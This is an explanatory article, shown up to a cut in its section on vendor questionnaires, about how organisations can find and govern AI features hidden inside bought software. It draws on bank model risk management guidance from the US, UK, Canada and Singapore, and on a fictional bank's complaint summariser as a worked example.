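# Governing AI embedded unnoticed in third-party software: lessons from bank model risk management

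## What is embedded AI, and how does it enter an organisation unnoticed?

Embedded AI is an artificial intelligence component inside a product that an organisation bought for another main purpose. A payroll package may contain software that flags odd expense claims, and a video-meeting service may start to produce minutes that the organisation did not request. The buyer is the organisation that uses the product and is responsible for the results, and the vendor is the company that sells it. Buyers often do not know that the component is there, because they were looking for payroll or meeting software.

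Embedded AI includes more than chatbots, and much of it is probably old-fashioned scoring that users never see presented as AI. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for finance, defines AI broadly as machines simulating human intelligence in tasks such as learning and decision-making. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees to produce a score, was the most common technique, accounting for 32% of the uses that firms reported. Transformers, the type of model behind today's language models, accounted for 10%.

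Banks have a long written record of dealing with a version of this problem through model risk management, which means listing, testing, monitoring and limiting models so that their errors do not cause harm. US regulators told banks in 2011 to list and test the models they rely on, including those they buy, and replaced that guidance in April 2026.

### What the term covers

A clerk who pastes customers' letters into a public chatbot without permission has also brought AI into the organisation. Security staff usually call this shadow AI, and the remedy starts with giving the clerk a clear rule and perhaps an approved tool. With embedded AI, nobody has broken a rule, because the purchasing department approved the product and staff use it as the vendor intended.

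AI-washing is nearly the opposite problem, where a vendor advertises AI that the product does not contain, or barely contains. A buyer who relies on marketing material can record AI where there is none and miss it where the vendor saw no advantage in mentioning it.

Surveys mostly count third-party AI, which is any AI that comes from outside the organisation. Embedded AI is the subset that arrives as part of another product. A bank that rents a language model to build its own assistant is using third-party AI, but not embedded AI, because it chose the model deliberately. A component is still embedded after the buyer has found and recorded it.

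It seems sensible to use this wide definition to find embedded AI, then quickly sort what is found by consequence. The definition covers even spam filters and spelling correctors, and no organisation would want to keep a file on each. But how much a component matters depends on where and how it is used. A tool that summarises text is harmless on canteen feedback and much less so on complaints about repossession, and the buyer cannot sort one from the other until it knows that both are there.

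### An invented bank

Aldmoor Bank is a fictional, mid-sized bank that serves as an example. It runs 300 vendor products, from its account ledger to its door-entry system, and two of them are relevant here.

The first product is a fraud-scoring tool. It gives every card payment a score from 0 to 999, and Aldmoor holds any payment that scores above 900 until someone has checked it. Under bank guidance, the tool contains a model, which is a quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate. Here the inputs are the amount, the shop, the hour and the customer's habits, and the estimate is how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The exact wording of that definition determines which software the guidance covers. Aldmoor bought the tool for its scores, so everyone involved knows it contains a model. The model is listed in the model inventory, the bank-wide register of each model's owner,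 purpose, limits and test dates.

It has also been validated, which means that people independent of the developer tested whether the model works for Aldmoor's particular use. Testing for that use is important. Suppose many of Aldmoor's customers are farmers, who buy little for months and then spend £40,000 on a machine. A tool that works well at a city bank may stop half of those purchases, and the vendor's own test results would not show this.

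The other product is Aldmoor's customer-service suite, which the bank bought in 2023 to log calls and complaints and send them to the right desk. It contained no AI at the time. In spring 2026 a routine update from the vendor adds a text summariser, which puts a three-sentence summary above each long complaint. To produce the summary, the suite sends the text to another company, which runs the language model and has no contract with Aldmoor. Aldmoor's software list includes the suite, but its model inventory omits the summariser, which nobody has validated.

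A customer writes two pages to Aldmoor about a wrongly charged fee. Halfway down the second page, she mentions that her husband has died and that she cannot keep up with the bills. The summary mentions only the fee, so a handler with forty open cases refunds it, apologises and closes the file. The suite has run without error and no alarm has gone off, but Aldmoor has missed a customer it would have treated quite differently under its own bereavement policy.

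### Five ways in

The simplest way for AI to enter an organisation unnoticed is inside a product that already contains it at purchase but isn't labelled as such. In December 2023 the University of Waterloo in Canada got new snack machines on its campus, after signing a deal with Adaria to stock and maintain them. They were gone by February 2024. Academica's *IPC report finds campus vending machines breached privacy rights* describes how the machines recorded video of people buying snacks to estimate their age range and gender. After students complained, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario investigated. Its revised report, *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025), found that the cameras and face-detection software captured identifiable images of faces, which counts as collecting personal information under Ontario law. Press accounts often say "facial recognition", which matches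 a face to a known person, but the finding concerns detection, which finds a face in an image. A purchasing officer reading a contract for snack machines has no obvious reason to ask about machine learning.

AI can also arrive later, through a software update. Aldmoor reviewed its customer-service suite carefully before signing the contract. But the vendor runs the suite on its own servers and staff use it through a browser, so Aldmoor has no installation to prompt another review. Staff log in one Monday and find a new panel. If the IT team examines releases at all, it rightly checks whether anything has broken, but that check doesn't identify new AI.

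Google added AI to Workspace, its package of email, documents and meetings, in this way. In January 2025 it announced that Gemini, its AI assistant, would become part of the Business and Enterprise plans. Until then, customers who wanted Gemini had paid extra for it. Google raised the price of the plans at the same time, so organisations that had turned down the add-on now received it and paid for it. The change was public, but a notice about subscription prices goes to whoever manages subscriptions, and that person may never have met the people who keep the model inventory.

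An update can add an AI feature to software, but the default setting determines whether it runs when nobody has made a decision. Defaults are therefore a separate way for AI to enter unnoticed, because a buyer may know that a feature exists without knowing that it is active. On 16 February 2026 the European Parliament told its members by email that it had disabled "built-in artificial intelligence features" on their work tablets. Some of these features sent data to cloud services for tasks that the device could have done itself, and the IT department could not guarantee that the data was safe, according to the Politico report relayed in Slashdot's *EU Parliament Blocks AI Features Over Cyber, Privacy Fears*. The disabled features included writing assistants, as The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reports. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that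 keeps a public log of AI incidents, recorded the decision as a precaution with no actual harm reported, in *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026). The Parliament's own staff still had to find the features, assess them and turn them off, whether or not members had been using them.

AI can also come from a fourth party, a supplier to the vendor. Aldmoor deals with the maker of its software suite, which deals with the language-model company that supplies the summariser. The Waterloo machines had a longer supply chain. The university had signed with Adaria, which stocked the machines. Adaria had reportedly leased or bought them from Mars, the confectionery company, which had in turn contracted with a software firm, according to *Information watchdog addresses UW responsibility in vending machine privacy violations* (2025) in the student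 newspaper Imprint.

A theft in August 2025 shows how a breach can spread along such a chain. Salesloft, a maker of sales software, sold an AI chat product called Drift, which companies put on their websites and connected to their customer records at Salesforce, a database provider. Attackers stole the access tokens, the digital keys Drift used for those connections, and copied data from hundreds of companies. One was Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and the stolen data included text that Cloudflare's own customers had written in support requests. For those customers Salesloft was a fourth party, and most had presumably never heard of it. The AI in Drift did not malfunction, and the same theft could have happened with a product that contained no AI. The case shows only that a chat tool needs access to records to be useful, and that this access exposes people two contracts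 away.

Finally, a vendor can replace the model behind a feature after the buyer has approved it, while the feature's name and button stay the same. If the vendor does not tell the buyer, this is a silent model change. Well-documented cases in business software are hard to find, as one would expect if such changes usually go unnoticed. The closest public example is a change that users did notice. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from the ChatGPT menu. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. They had noticed because they talked to the model every day and liked its manner. Staff do not use a summariser in a complaints system that way, so Aldmoor would need deliberate tests to detect the same change.

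These routes overlap a good deal. Waterloo's machines were unlabelled and involved a fourth party, while Aldmoor's summariser arrived in an update, ran by default and depends on a company that may change its model next month. The routes are worth distinguishing because each bypasses a different check. A questionnaire before purchase might have revealed the cameras, but it could not have revealed the summariser, which did not exist when Aldmoor bought the suite.

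### Who answers for it

The Ontario commissioner accepted that the university had not known about the face detection, but still faulted it for failing to do the due diligence that would have revealed the privacy problem. The commissioner recommended that the university identify and assess such risks when it enters agreements. Financial regulators take the same position. Wraight (2026) notes in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that UK firms remain responsible for their own due diligence and risk management on third-party arrangements. This applies even to arrangements with the large cloud providers that UK authorities now oversee directly.

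A decent argument against putting the burden on the buyer is that the vendor, unlike the buyer, can inspect, change or withdraw the model. *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* (McKenzie, 2026), an opinion piece in the trade paper American Banker, describes banks as becoming accountable for decision-making systems that they did not design and have no real insight into. After engaging with around 140 firms during 2025, the FCA acknowledged that it is a "challenge" for them to judge whether supplier-led AI activity fits their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

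One reason to hold the buyer responsible is that only the buyer knows how the software is used. The company that makes Aldmoor's summariser does not know that the tool is processing a bereaved customer's letter, or what Aldmoor has promised such customers. The customer also has no contract with anyone else in the chain, so if Aldmoor does not answer to her, it is hard to see who will.

Regulators, financial firms and AI vendors disagree about who should bear primary responsibility. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions, including all three groups. Among regulators, 38% would place primary responsibility on the regulated institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide case by case. A bank and its vendor may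 therefore sign a contract with different ideas of who is responsible for the model, and the regulator may hold a third view.

### How common is third-party AI?

The best series of figures comes from the UK, where the Bank of England and the FCA found in 2022 that third parties had supplied 17% of the AI uses that firms reported. In 2024, with 118 firms responding, the share was a third. It was much higher in human resources (65%), risk and compliance (64%), and operations and IT (56%). Third parties therefore supplied most of the AI uses even in risk and compliance, where one would expect to find the people who check other departments' models.

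The next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. The survey found that 86% of the firms were using AI and that the third-party share had risen to 39% of all reported systems. Among systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning that a failure would seriously affect customers or the firm, the third-party share had risen from 35% to 53%, according to Wraight.

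Those shares imply that a third-party system was about as likely as an in-house one to be rated high-materiality in 2024, but nearly 1.8 times as likely by 2026. Firms may now be buying AI for their most important work, or they may have built many minor tools themselves, or both. The second explanation fits the fall in high-materiality systems from 16% of the total to around 7%, even though their number rose. The regulators warn that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparisons between years.

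Firms know much less about the AI they buy than the AI they build. In 2024, 46% of respondents reported only partial understanding of the AI they used, against 34% who claimed complete understanding, and the Bank of England attributed the gap largely to third-party models. In 2026, when the questions were more specific, 24% reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. The most common governance difficulty, named by 54%, was applying model risk management to vendor-supplied models. These firms have years of practice at testing models, so buyers without that practice are unlikely to be doing better.

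According to the Cambridge figures, 63% of financial firms run internal workflows on external foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other companies adapt for their own uses. Financial firms, vendors and regulators all used OpenAI more than any other provider, and 76% of the financial firms used it. Firms chose most of this AI knowingly, so the figures do not measure embedded AI. They do suggest that a bank's own assistant and several of its vendors' products may all depend on the same model, and would then change together when the provider changes it.

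These numbers depend heavily on who answers and what they count as AI. In early 2025, a UK government department found that 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. A few months earlier, the Bank of England and the FCA had found that 75% of financial firms had done so. The two surveys covered different populations, and large firms adopt AI much sooner than small ones. The totals in the 2026 survey also depend on a few respondents, with ten firms accounting for 43% of the systems reported.

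More basically, a survey can only collect what respondents know. Whoever fills in the form at Aldmoor will work from the model inventory, which doesn't include the summariser. Respondents seem to be aware of this gap, although nobody can report how many embedded models they have. In 2024 they put "embedded or 'hidden' models" among the three risks they expected to grow most over the next three years, along with third-party dependencies and model complexity.

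Because firms overlook some of the AI in vendor products, published figures for third-party AI are likely to be too low, and no one can say by how much. Suppose Aldmoor reports 40 AI systems, 24 of its own and 16 from vendors, a third-party share of 40%. If its 300 products also contain 20 unrecorded AI features, all from vendors, the true share is 36 out of 60, or 60%. The trend is also doubtful, because part of the rise since 2022 may come from firms finding AI they already had. If Aldmoor searched its products properly this winter, its reported share would rise from 40% to 60% without any new AI.

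## What do bank rules ask of models bought from vendors, and which AI do they cover?

Aldmoor's model inventory includes its fraud tool but not its summariser, partly because nobody at the bank knew the summariser existed. A bank that knew might still have left it out, because bank guidance covers only software that meets its definition of a model, and a tool that writes three sentences of text may not. Since 2011, US regulators have been fairly consistent about the main things a bank should do with a model it buys. For embedded AI, the more important question is which software counts as a model, and regulators have been less consistent about that.

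### The 2011 procedure

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the original guidance together in April 2011. The Federal Reserve is the US central bank and also supervises many banks, while the OCC supervises banks with a national charter. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that came with it.

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as any "quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs can be opinions or expert judgement, as long as the output is quantitative. Under the guidance, a bank should test every part of the model. In Aldmoor's fraud tool, that means the payment data going in, the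 calculation, and the screen that shows staff the result. The screen needs testing because a correct score is of little use if it appears beside the wrong payment.

Next, the bank lists the model in a firm-wide inventory. The business unit that uses a model owns it and is responsible for promptly identifying new or changed models. Someone must maintain the inventory, and internal audit should check that it is accurate and complete. But the guidance contains no method for finding models that nobody has reported. This gap was probably smaller in 2011, when a bank usually knew it had bought a model.

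The bank then validates the model, before first use if it can. Validation includes judging conceptual soundness, which is whether the design, data and assumptions suit the model's purpose. For the fraud tool, a validator would ask whether the vendor's data included customers like Aldmoor's farmers. If validation reveals a serious flaw, the bank should tightly restrict the model's use or reject it.

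Once the model is running, the bank monitors it, because customers and markets change even when the software does not. Monitoring includes benchmarking, which compares the model's outputs with those of another model or data source, and tracking overrides, the cases where staff ignore or reverse the model's result. If Aldmoor's staff release nearly every payment that the tool holds, the tool probably needs work. The regulators also wanted banks to let only approved people change the code and to keep a record of every change. Aldmoor cannot enforce this on software that runs on a vendor's servers.

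Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what later happened. For the fraud tool, that means counting how many high-scoring payments turned out to be fraudulent and how many frauds had low scores.

All this work needs what the regulators called "effective challenge", critical analysis by informed, objective people with enough influence to get changes made. With a bought model, influence is the hardest of these requirements to meet. Aldmoor's validators cannot rewrite the vendor's code, but they can move the threshold of 900 or recommend that Aldmoor stop using the tool. Their challenge therefore mostly affects how the bank uses the model.

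Finally, the bank reviews each model at least once a year. This review may just confirm that the earlier validation still holds, while the full validation is repeated at a fixed interval the bank chooses. The two are easy to confuse. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks, which are mostly small and local, to validate their models every year, according to a footnote in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

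### What changed when the model came from a vendor

The Federal Reserve and OCC recognised that bought models are harder to check because the expertise is outside the bank and parts of the product are trade secrets. They still wanted banks to apply the same principles to these models as to their own, with a "somewhat modified" process.

Before buying a model, a bank should require the vendor to explain the product's components, design and intended use, so that the bank can judge whether the model fits its customers and risks. The vendor should also provide test results showing that the product works, and state the model's assumptions, its limitations and where its use may cause problems. After the sale, the vendor should keep monitoring the model and disclose the results to its clients. The regulators addressed all this to banks, so a vendor's main reason to cooperate was the prospect of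 a sale, which gave large banks leverage that small ones often lacked.

The bank must then validate its own use of the product. When the vendor doesn't disclose its code, the regulators expected banks to rely more on benchmarking and sensitivity analysis, which means changing inputs in a controlled way and seeing how the outputs change. For example, a tester might submit two payments that differ only in amount, £400 and £40,000, and compare the scores. The bank should also find out what data the vendor used to build the model, justify any customisation, and judge the model's performance against the bank's own outcomes.

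Finally, the regulators wanted banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and to have a contingency plan in case the contract ended or the vendor went out of business or stopped supporting the model. Aldmoor's plan might be a short list of crude rules and extra staff to check payments by hand.

These provisions suit the fraud tool because Aldmoor went looking for a model and could ask questions before it signed. Aldmoor had no selection process for the summariser in which to demand evidence, and the vendor had already made its sale. The guidance calls for validation after a material change to a model, but adding a model to software that had none is not quite the same, and someone at the bank still has to notice the addition.

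### What the regulators kept and dropped in 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, replaced the 2011 guidance. The new document, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is much shorter. Banks had been asking for changes. A trade group for US consumer banks supported applying model risk principles to AI and its vendors, but complained that supervisors interpreted the guidance inconsistently (CBA, 2025).

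| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the vendor | Banks should require development evidence, test results and stated limitations | Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance |
| Closed code | Banks may need to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | The vendor section acknowledges the problem but names no substitute tests |
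| Monitoring | Banks monitor with their own outcomes; vendors also monitor and disclose results | Banks' monitoring and outcomes analysis remain; vendors' disclosure does not |
| Losing the vendor | Banks should have a contingency plan | No provision |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Model inventory | Banks should maintain one for the whole firm | "Common industry practice" |
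| Banks covered | All supervised banks, in proportion to size and model use | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Consequence of departing from it | Unstated, though the text refers to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

The last row probably matters most. Supervisory criticism is how examiners, the officials who inspect banks, tell a bank that it must fix something. The 2011 guidance was not binding either, but its references to supervisory expectations left banks unsure how examiners would treat a departure from it, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains. Under the new promise, a bank can skip a validation without facing criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act if poor model risk management results in unsafe or unsound practices or breaches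 of law.

The change is part of a wider argument about supervision. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks.

The size threshold has also risen a lot. The San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) said that the original guidance applied, as appropriate, to every organisation the Federal Reserve supervised. When the FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, it generally exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets. The threshold is now $30 billion, and the great majority of US banks fall below it. A smaller bank may still be covered if it has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking.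 But small banks are the most likely to buy models instead of building them, so the threshold excludes many of the buyers who would find a vendor section most useful.

The regulators also replaced detailed duties for directors and auditors with shorter, general principles such as clear roles and accountability, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A bank can now decide how closely its board should follow model risk management.

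### A lighter touch or a higher bar?

Advisers disagree about whether the new vendor section lowers or raises what regulators expect of banks. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sees "a lighter touch". It points out that the regulators now describe understanding and monitoring a vendor's model as sound practice, and no longer explicitly require contingency plans. It says banks that depend heavily on vendors' models should consider that omission carefully.

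Charles River Associates (CRA), a consultancy, reads the same paragraphs as raising the requirements for banks. Its *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) argues that banks must now understand a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance even when they cannot see the code. It calls this "a high bar" for small banks with little leverage over a major provider.

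The wording better supports Sullivan & Cromwell's reading. The 2011 guidance already contained everything CRA lists. It required banks to evaluate conceptual soundness, applied validation equally to bought models, and told banks to obtain information about the vendor's data. CRA also writes "must" where the regulators described sound practice, in a document they expressly made unenforceable. CRA sells help with overseeing vendor models, which may colour its reading. Sullivan & Cromwell overstates one contrast, though. It treats the admission that proprietary components limit what a bank can see as part of the lighter touch, but the 2011 guidance contained much the same admission.

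CRA has a point about the practical difficulty. In 2011 the regulators told banks what to demand from a vendor and which tests to rely on if the code was closed. The 2026 vendor section keeps the aim of understanding the model but omits both the demands and the tests, although the document still mentions benchmarking elsewhere. This reduces the pressure on careless banks, but it also leaves conscientious ones with less help. A small bank's purchasing manager, for example, could once show a vendor the regulators' list of demands, but now has only a general statement about sound practice.

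### Which software counts as a model?

The guidance covers only tools that meet its definition of a model, which the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies narrowed in 2026. A model must now be a "complex" quantitative method, but the guidance does not define "complex". It must apply statistical, economic or financial theories, while the 2011 version also accepted mathematical theories, "techniques, and assumptions". The output must still be a quantitative estimate.

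Some of the dropped words may matter, since CRA suggests that the new definition may exclude k-means clustering, a common machine-learning method that groups similar customers. The method is mathematical, but whether it applies a statistical theory is debatable. It can still do harm if a bank treats one group worse than another.

The agencies also excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and deterministic rule-based software, which follows fixed rules and so always gives the same answer to the same input. Regulators had already indicated in 2021 that simple tools for flagging suspicious transactions by a single factor were not models, according to Sullivan & Cromwell. The exclusion applies only where no statistical, economic or financial theory underlies the software's design or use. Suppose a product holds every payment above £5,000 to a new recipient. The rule is outside the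 definition of a model if someone at the vendor picked £5,000 because it seemed about right, but arguably inside it if the vendor derived the figure from a statistical study of past fraud. The buyer sees the same behaviour in both cases.

The guidance's largest exclusion is in a footnote, which leaves out generative AI (which produces new text, images or code) and agentic AI (which plans and carries out several steps by itself) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still applies to other AI. According to the footnote, banks should use their general risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for anything the guidance excludes.

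The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* attributes the exclusion to the speed of the technology and argues that governance is still necessary. CRA agrees that the exclusion is "not a free pass". Both are right about the footnote. US regulators' separate 2023 guidance on third-party relationships also still covers the vendor as a supplier. But a general duty to manage risk is much easier to overlook than a specific instruction to validate a listed model. A manager who asks whether the summariser needs validation can now be told truthfully that the model guidance does not cover it, and may ask nothing further.

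It can also be hard to tell in practice which AI the guidance covers. CRA notes that agentic systems often contain traditional models, so one product may be partly inside the guidance and partly outside it. For example, an agent that handles loan applications might call an ordinary credit-scoring model. The bank would then have to validate the scoring model under the guidance and decide separately how to handle the agent that acts on the score.

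### How a vendor can classify itself out

A vendor may also tell banks that its products fall outside the rules. Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company best known for filtering dangerous email, sells to banks. Its *Banking Organizations and Validation of Vendor and Other Third-Party Products*, last updated in December 2025, states that the company "does not build financial models". It concludes that SR 11-7 does not apply and that banks need not include Proofpoint's products in their model risk management.

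The 2011 definition covers statistical methods whatever their subject and does not contain the term "financial models", so the conclusion does not follow from it. The Federal Reserve and OCC also listed "maintaining the formal control apparatus of the bank" among the uses of a model. An email filter that estimates how likely a message is to be fraudulent takes in data, applies statistics and produces a quantitative estimate, much as Aldmoor's fraud tool does for payments.

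Proofpoint's position has some merit. The regulators wrote the guidance for banks, so it never literally applied to vendors. Few banks would want to validate a spam filter as thoroughly as a credit model, and the guidance allowed them to do less where less was at stake. But the bank is responsible for deciding how much testing a model needs, since it has to deal with the consequences if, for example, a filter quarantines a customer's fraud report for two days.

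The statement gives Proofpoint an answer when a bank asks for development evidence and test results. A bank that accepts it will probably leave the product out of its inventory, and its validators may never see the product. Proofpoint did explain its reasoning, which a bank can compare with the definition, whereas a vendor that only describes its product as "workflow software" gives the bank no reasoning to check.

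### Aldmoor's two products at the gate

Aldmoor is British, but if it had a US national charter and $40 billion in assets, both versions of the guidance would cover its fraud tool. The tool uses statistical methods to turn payment data into a score, is complex by any ordinary standard, and is neither generative nor agentic. With $20 billion in assets, Aldmoor would generally fall outside the 2026 guidance, even with the same tool and customers.

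The summariser would probably have fallen outside the 2011 definition of a model, which required a quantitative output, because it produces text. The bank never sees or uses the probabilities that the language model calculates for each possible next word, though one could argue that these are quantitative estimates. A footnote in the 2011 guidance added that banks should apply "a rigorous control process" to qualitative approaches outside the definition. The 2026 exclusion therefore changed less for this product than it might appear. It removed the remaining doubt about whether the summariser was covered, and it replaced the expectation of rigorous control with whatever controls the bank's general risk management suggests.

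The change is larger for a slightly different feature. Suppose the vendor's next update gives each complaint an urgency score from 1 to 10, and handlers start with the highest scores. Under the 2011 definition, this feature would be a model because it turns data into a quantitative estimate. Under the 2026 guidance, its status depends on how the vendor produces the score. The feature is a model if the vendor trained decision trees on past complaints, but if it uses a language model to generate the score, the feature is generative AI and falls outside the guidance. A wrong score would delay the response to the bereaved customer in either case.

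Aldmoor cannot tell from the screen which method the vendor uses, and the vendor could switch methods in an update. So for embedded AI, the 2026 test depends on information the buyer often lacks. A test based on how the feature affects customers would be easier for a buyer to apply.

The new guidance also defines model risk more narrowly, as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 version included poor business decisions and damage to reputation as well. Failing to notice that a customer has lost her husband costs Aldmoor almost nothing in the short run, so even if the summariser counted as a model, a bank could rate its risk as low. CRA makes a similar point about fair lending, where a model's failure is a legal problem before it becomes a financial one, and advises banks to weigh both kinds of harm.

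### The UK, Canada and Singapore

Other countries copied the structure of the 2011 guidance but have since moved in the opposite direction from the US on scope. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied supervisory statement SS1/23 since May 2024. CRA describes it as recasting the American ideas as five principles. Its definition of a model resembles the 2011 one but also allows qualitative output, which matters a good deal for language models because a summary of a complaint then counts as the output of a model. The PRA also wants banks to consider applying model controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, which the US agencies exclude.

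Both of Aldmoor's products would count as models under SS1/23. But the statement is aimed at banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, and a mid-sized bank may well lack that permission. A wider definition also doesn't make vendors' models easier to test.

Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 in 2025, effective 1 May 2027. CRA describes the guideline's definition of a model as covering essentially any algorithm that processes data into an output, including AI that nobody can inspect. On that reading, a Canadian bank would have to treat the summariser, the urgency score and probably the email filter as models. Most of the effort would go into deciding which of them deserve serious attention.

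Singapore's approach covers AI whether or not it counts as a model. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published a paper in 2024 on practices it had seen at banks, and in November 2025 it consulted on AI risk management guidelines that would cover generative AI and agents. In July 2026 CRA still cited only the 2024 paper, and described the Singaporean approach as resting on inventories, assessments of materiality, fairness and explainability. A bank there would list the summariser because it is AI, and then decide how much it matters.

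The European Union has gone further with a binding law, the AI Act, that classifies AI by its use. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, whatever technique they use. Under a provisional agreement of May 2026, the obligations for these systems would apply from December 2027.

A bank that operates in several countries could therefore have a feature that counts as a model in London and Toronto but not in New York. CRA advises keeping one inventory of every use of AI and of models, then working out which rules apply to each. That seems sensible for other buyers too, since it lets them record what their software contains without first deciding what the law requires.

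### What US examiners now ask

When the three US agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in April 2026, the OCC announced that they would issue a request for information "in the near future". The request would invite banks and others to comment on model risk management in general, and banks' use of AI in particular, before regulators decide what to do. CRA still described it as planned in July, and there is no sign that the agencies had issued it by early December.

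By June 2026, staff from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already asking banks detailed questions about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The examiners asked whether an AI system could reach or infer data beyond its authorised limits, and whether the bank could shut it down. They also asked whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's standards. Reuters' sources said the questions were meant only to improve the regulators' understanding.

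Some of these questions go beyond the new guidance. In June, examiners asked about contingency plans for AI failures, two months after their agencies dropped the contingency plan for vendor models from the guidance. They also asked about subcontractors, whom the vendor section does not mention in either version. A bank that read the April document as permission to stop planning for the loss of a vendor would have had trouble answering the examiners' questions.

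State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that state examiners may use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Many of those banks are well below the $30 billion threshold, so examiners may ask about their AI even though the federal guidance on models is not aimed at them. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely, even without new rules.

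In November the OCC partly filled the gap left by the footnote. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' AI. The term "super intelligence" comes from a recent executive order and here means the technologies that US law had previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential, rather than machines that surpass humans. In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) explains that the document applies more to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers the rest. Vendor risk is one of the framework's sixteen components.

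The framework sorts AI differently from the April guidance. Examiners may consider the consequences of a failure, how much the bank has delegated to the system and how closely people oversee it, rather than how sophisticated the technique is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The simple agent might not count as a model under the April definition.

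This approach suits embedded AI better, but it still depends on someone asking what a feature is for. Aldmoor's summariser determines what a busy handler learns about a customer, but it looks like internal drafting assistance, which the OCC gives as an example of lower risk. An examiner would discover its real effect only by watching someone work through a queue of complaints.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework creates no new expectations or enforceable standards for banks, but finds it a useful guide to what examiners may consider. A bank may document what a system is for, what data it can reach and when a person should step in, both before the system goes into use and after any material change. Banks may also adapt the usual model checks where a system relies on a third party's model or one that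 its provider updates continuously, and the summariser's model is both third-party and continuously updated.

By October the questions had become more specific. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about advanced AI, including whether they used Chinese-developed technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems. Aldmoor could answer for the AI it has built itself. To answer for its 300 vendor products, it would need to know which of them contain a language model and which company supplies the model, but its software list records neither.

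## How can an organisation find AI in software it already runs?

Aldmoor's complaint summariser runs entirely on other companies' computers. The vendor's server already holds each complaint and adds the summary before sending the page to the handler's browser. Aldmoor's network carries only the request and the finished page. Encryption hides the contents of both, and the server's address is the same as before the update. The update changed no files on Aldmoor's own machines.

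AI that runs on a vendor's servers therefore leaves the buyer almost no technical trace. Aldmoor can learn about it from the vendor, the vendor's published documents, or staff who have noticed the new panel. A search of the buyer's networks and computers finds only AI that runs on the buyer's equipment or that the equipment contacts directly. The search is still useful because it doesn't depend on what the vendor knows or admits.

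Organisations can easily forget to ask their own staff. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), reports that model risk teams at banks in Singapore typically play a key role in identifying AI. For example, they set up attestations, in which managers formally confirm what they use, or rule on whether a tool counts as AI. MAS has since proposed that financial firms assign clear roles for identifying AI across all relevant business areas, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. An attestation takes little time, perhaps an hour per manager, but it reveals only the AI that managers can recognise. Aldmoor's complaints manager would probably mention the summary panel but overlook a score that reorders the queue in the background.

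### Vendor questionnaires

A questionnaire can reveal any AI that the vendor knows about and is willing to disclose, including AI that runs on the vendor's own servers. The buyer lists its vendors, sends each the same questions, follows up with those that don't reply, and passes the answers to someone who can tell whether they make sense.

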